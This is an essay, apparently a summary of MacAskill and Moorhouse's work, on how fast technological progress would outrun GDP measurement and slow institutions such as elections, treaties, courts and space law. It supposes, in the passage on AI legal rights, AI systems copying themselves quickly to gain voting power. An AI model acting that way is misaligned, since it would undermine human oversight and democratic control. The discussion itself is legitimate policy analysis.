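In 1836, Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died at 58 from an infected abscess. A cheap course of antibiotics would probably have saved him. GDP counts what people pay for antibiotics, but not what the extra years of life are worth to them.

Economists can estimate that worth from how much pay people give up to avoid risk. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 of pay a year to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they give up $10 million to prevent one expected death. In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel used evidence of this kind to estimate that a lasting 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans. They estimated that a complete cure would be worth about $50 trillion, more than three times US GDP at the time.

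Faster research would mainly make the cure available sooner. If its benefits were the same every year and people discounted future benefits at 3% a year, the first ten years would account for 26% of their total value. Having the cure ten years sooner would then be worth about $13 trillion, or nearly a year of US output.

GDP might reflect almost none of this. Americans spend roughly $200 billion a year on cancer care. If a cheap pill replaced most of that care, GDP could even fall until the doctors and nurses found other work. Patients who lived longer might work longer too, but many would be retired, and their extra years would add little to GDP.

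The $50 trillion is only as reliable as the estimates of what people would pay, and a poor person can pay less than a rich one for the same year of life. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Jones on why people become much more willing to pay to live longer as they get richer. If the economy grew quickly, GDP would therefore miss an increasing share of what medical research achieved.

### Elections, courts and treaties

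If technology advanced ten times as fast, a US president's four-year term would contain 40 years of progress at today's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about rushed decisions, and also about institutions with fixed schedules, such as elections and treaty negotiations, which would be slow relative to technology even when nobody was rushing.

Governments spent about 12 years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, from 1980 to 1992, and it came into force in 1997. If technology advanced ten times as fast, the equivalent of 120 years of progress at today's pace would happen during the negotiations alone. Similarly, by the end of a lawsuit over a harmful product that took three years, including appeals, the product would be as outdated as a 30-year-old product is today.

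Slow adoption would give governments some of that time back, since a discovery that takes 20 years to reach most factories leaves 20 years to regulate it. The delay helps least with weapons. A new battery has to spread widely to change the economy, but one country or group could do enormous harm with a new biological weapon before anyone else had it.

Deciding whether AI systems should have legal rights would become harder. Nobody knows whether such systems could be conscious, and companies would have reasons to confuse the question. Those that sell AI companions would profit from AI that seems to have feelings, while those that sell AI labour would profit from AI that denies having any. If every copy had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would gain power. A legislature might normally study the question for decades, but it could face billions of AI systems within a few years.

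Another question is who may claim resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement, has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that built solar plants and mines in space first could become far more powerful than all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that it could keep that lead permanently. They suggest a temporary agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the solar system without wide approval, to allow time for better rules.

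AI could speed up deliberation too. AI advisers could forecast the effects of a law, check the arguments for it and explain it to each legislator for as long as they wanted. AI negotiators might find agreements that people miss. Two governments could each reveal secrets to an AI system that reported only the agreed terms and then deleted the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that such help could be significant but that people would still have to understand and trust the advice.

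Official schedules are also easier to change than the speed at which cells grow. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. One possible reason is that the US regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A legislature could shorten that notice period, or let the regulator waive it in an emergency. But notice periods give outsiders time to object, and fixed terms of office let voters judge a government by its results. AI could write a treaty in minutes, but citizens might still reasonably want months to argue about it.

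Governments could make some agreements before the technology arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China, which don't know who will build superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so both could gain from a binding promise to share. Once one of them had built it, that country would no longer have a reason to make the promise, however quickly AI could negotiate it.
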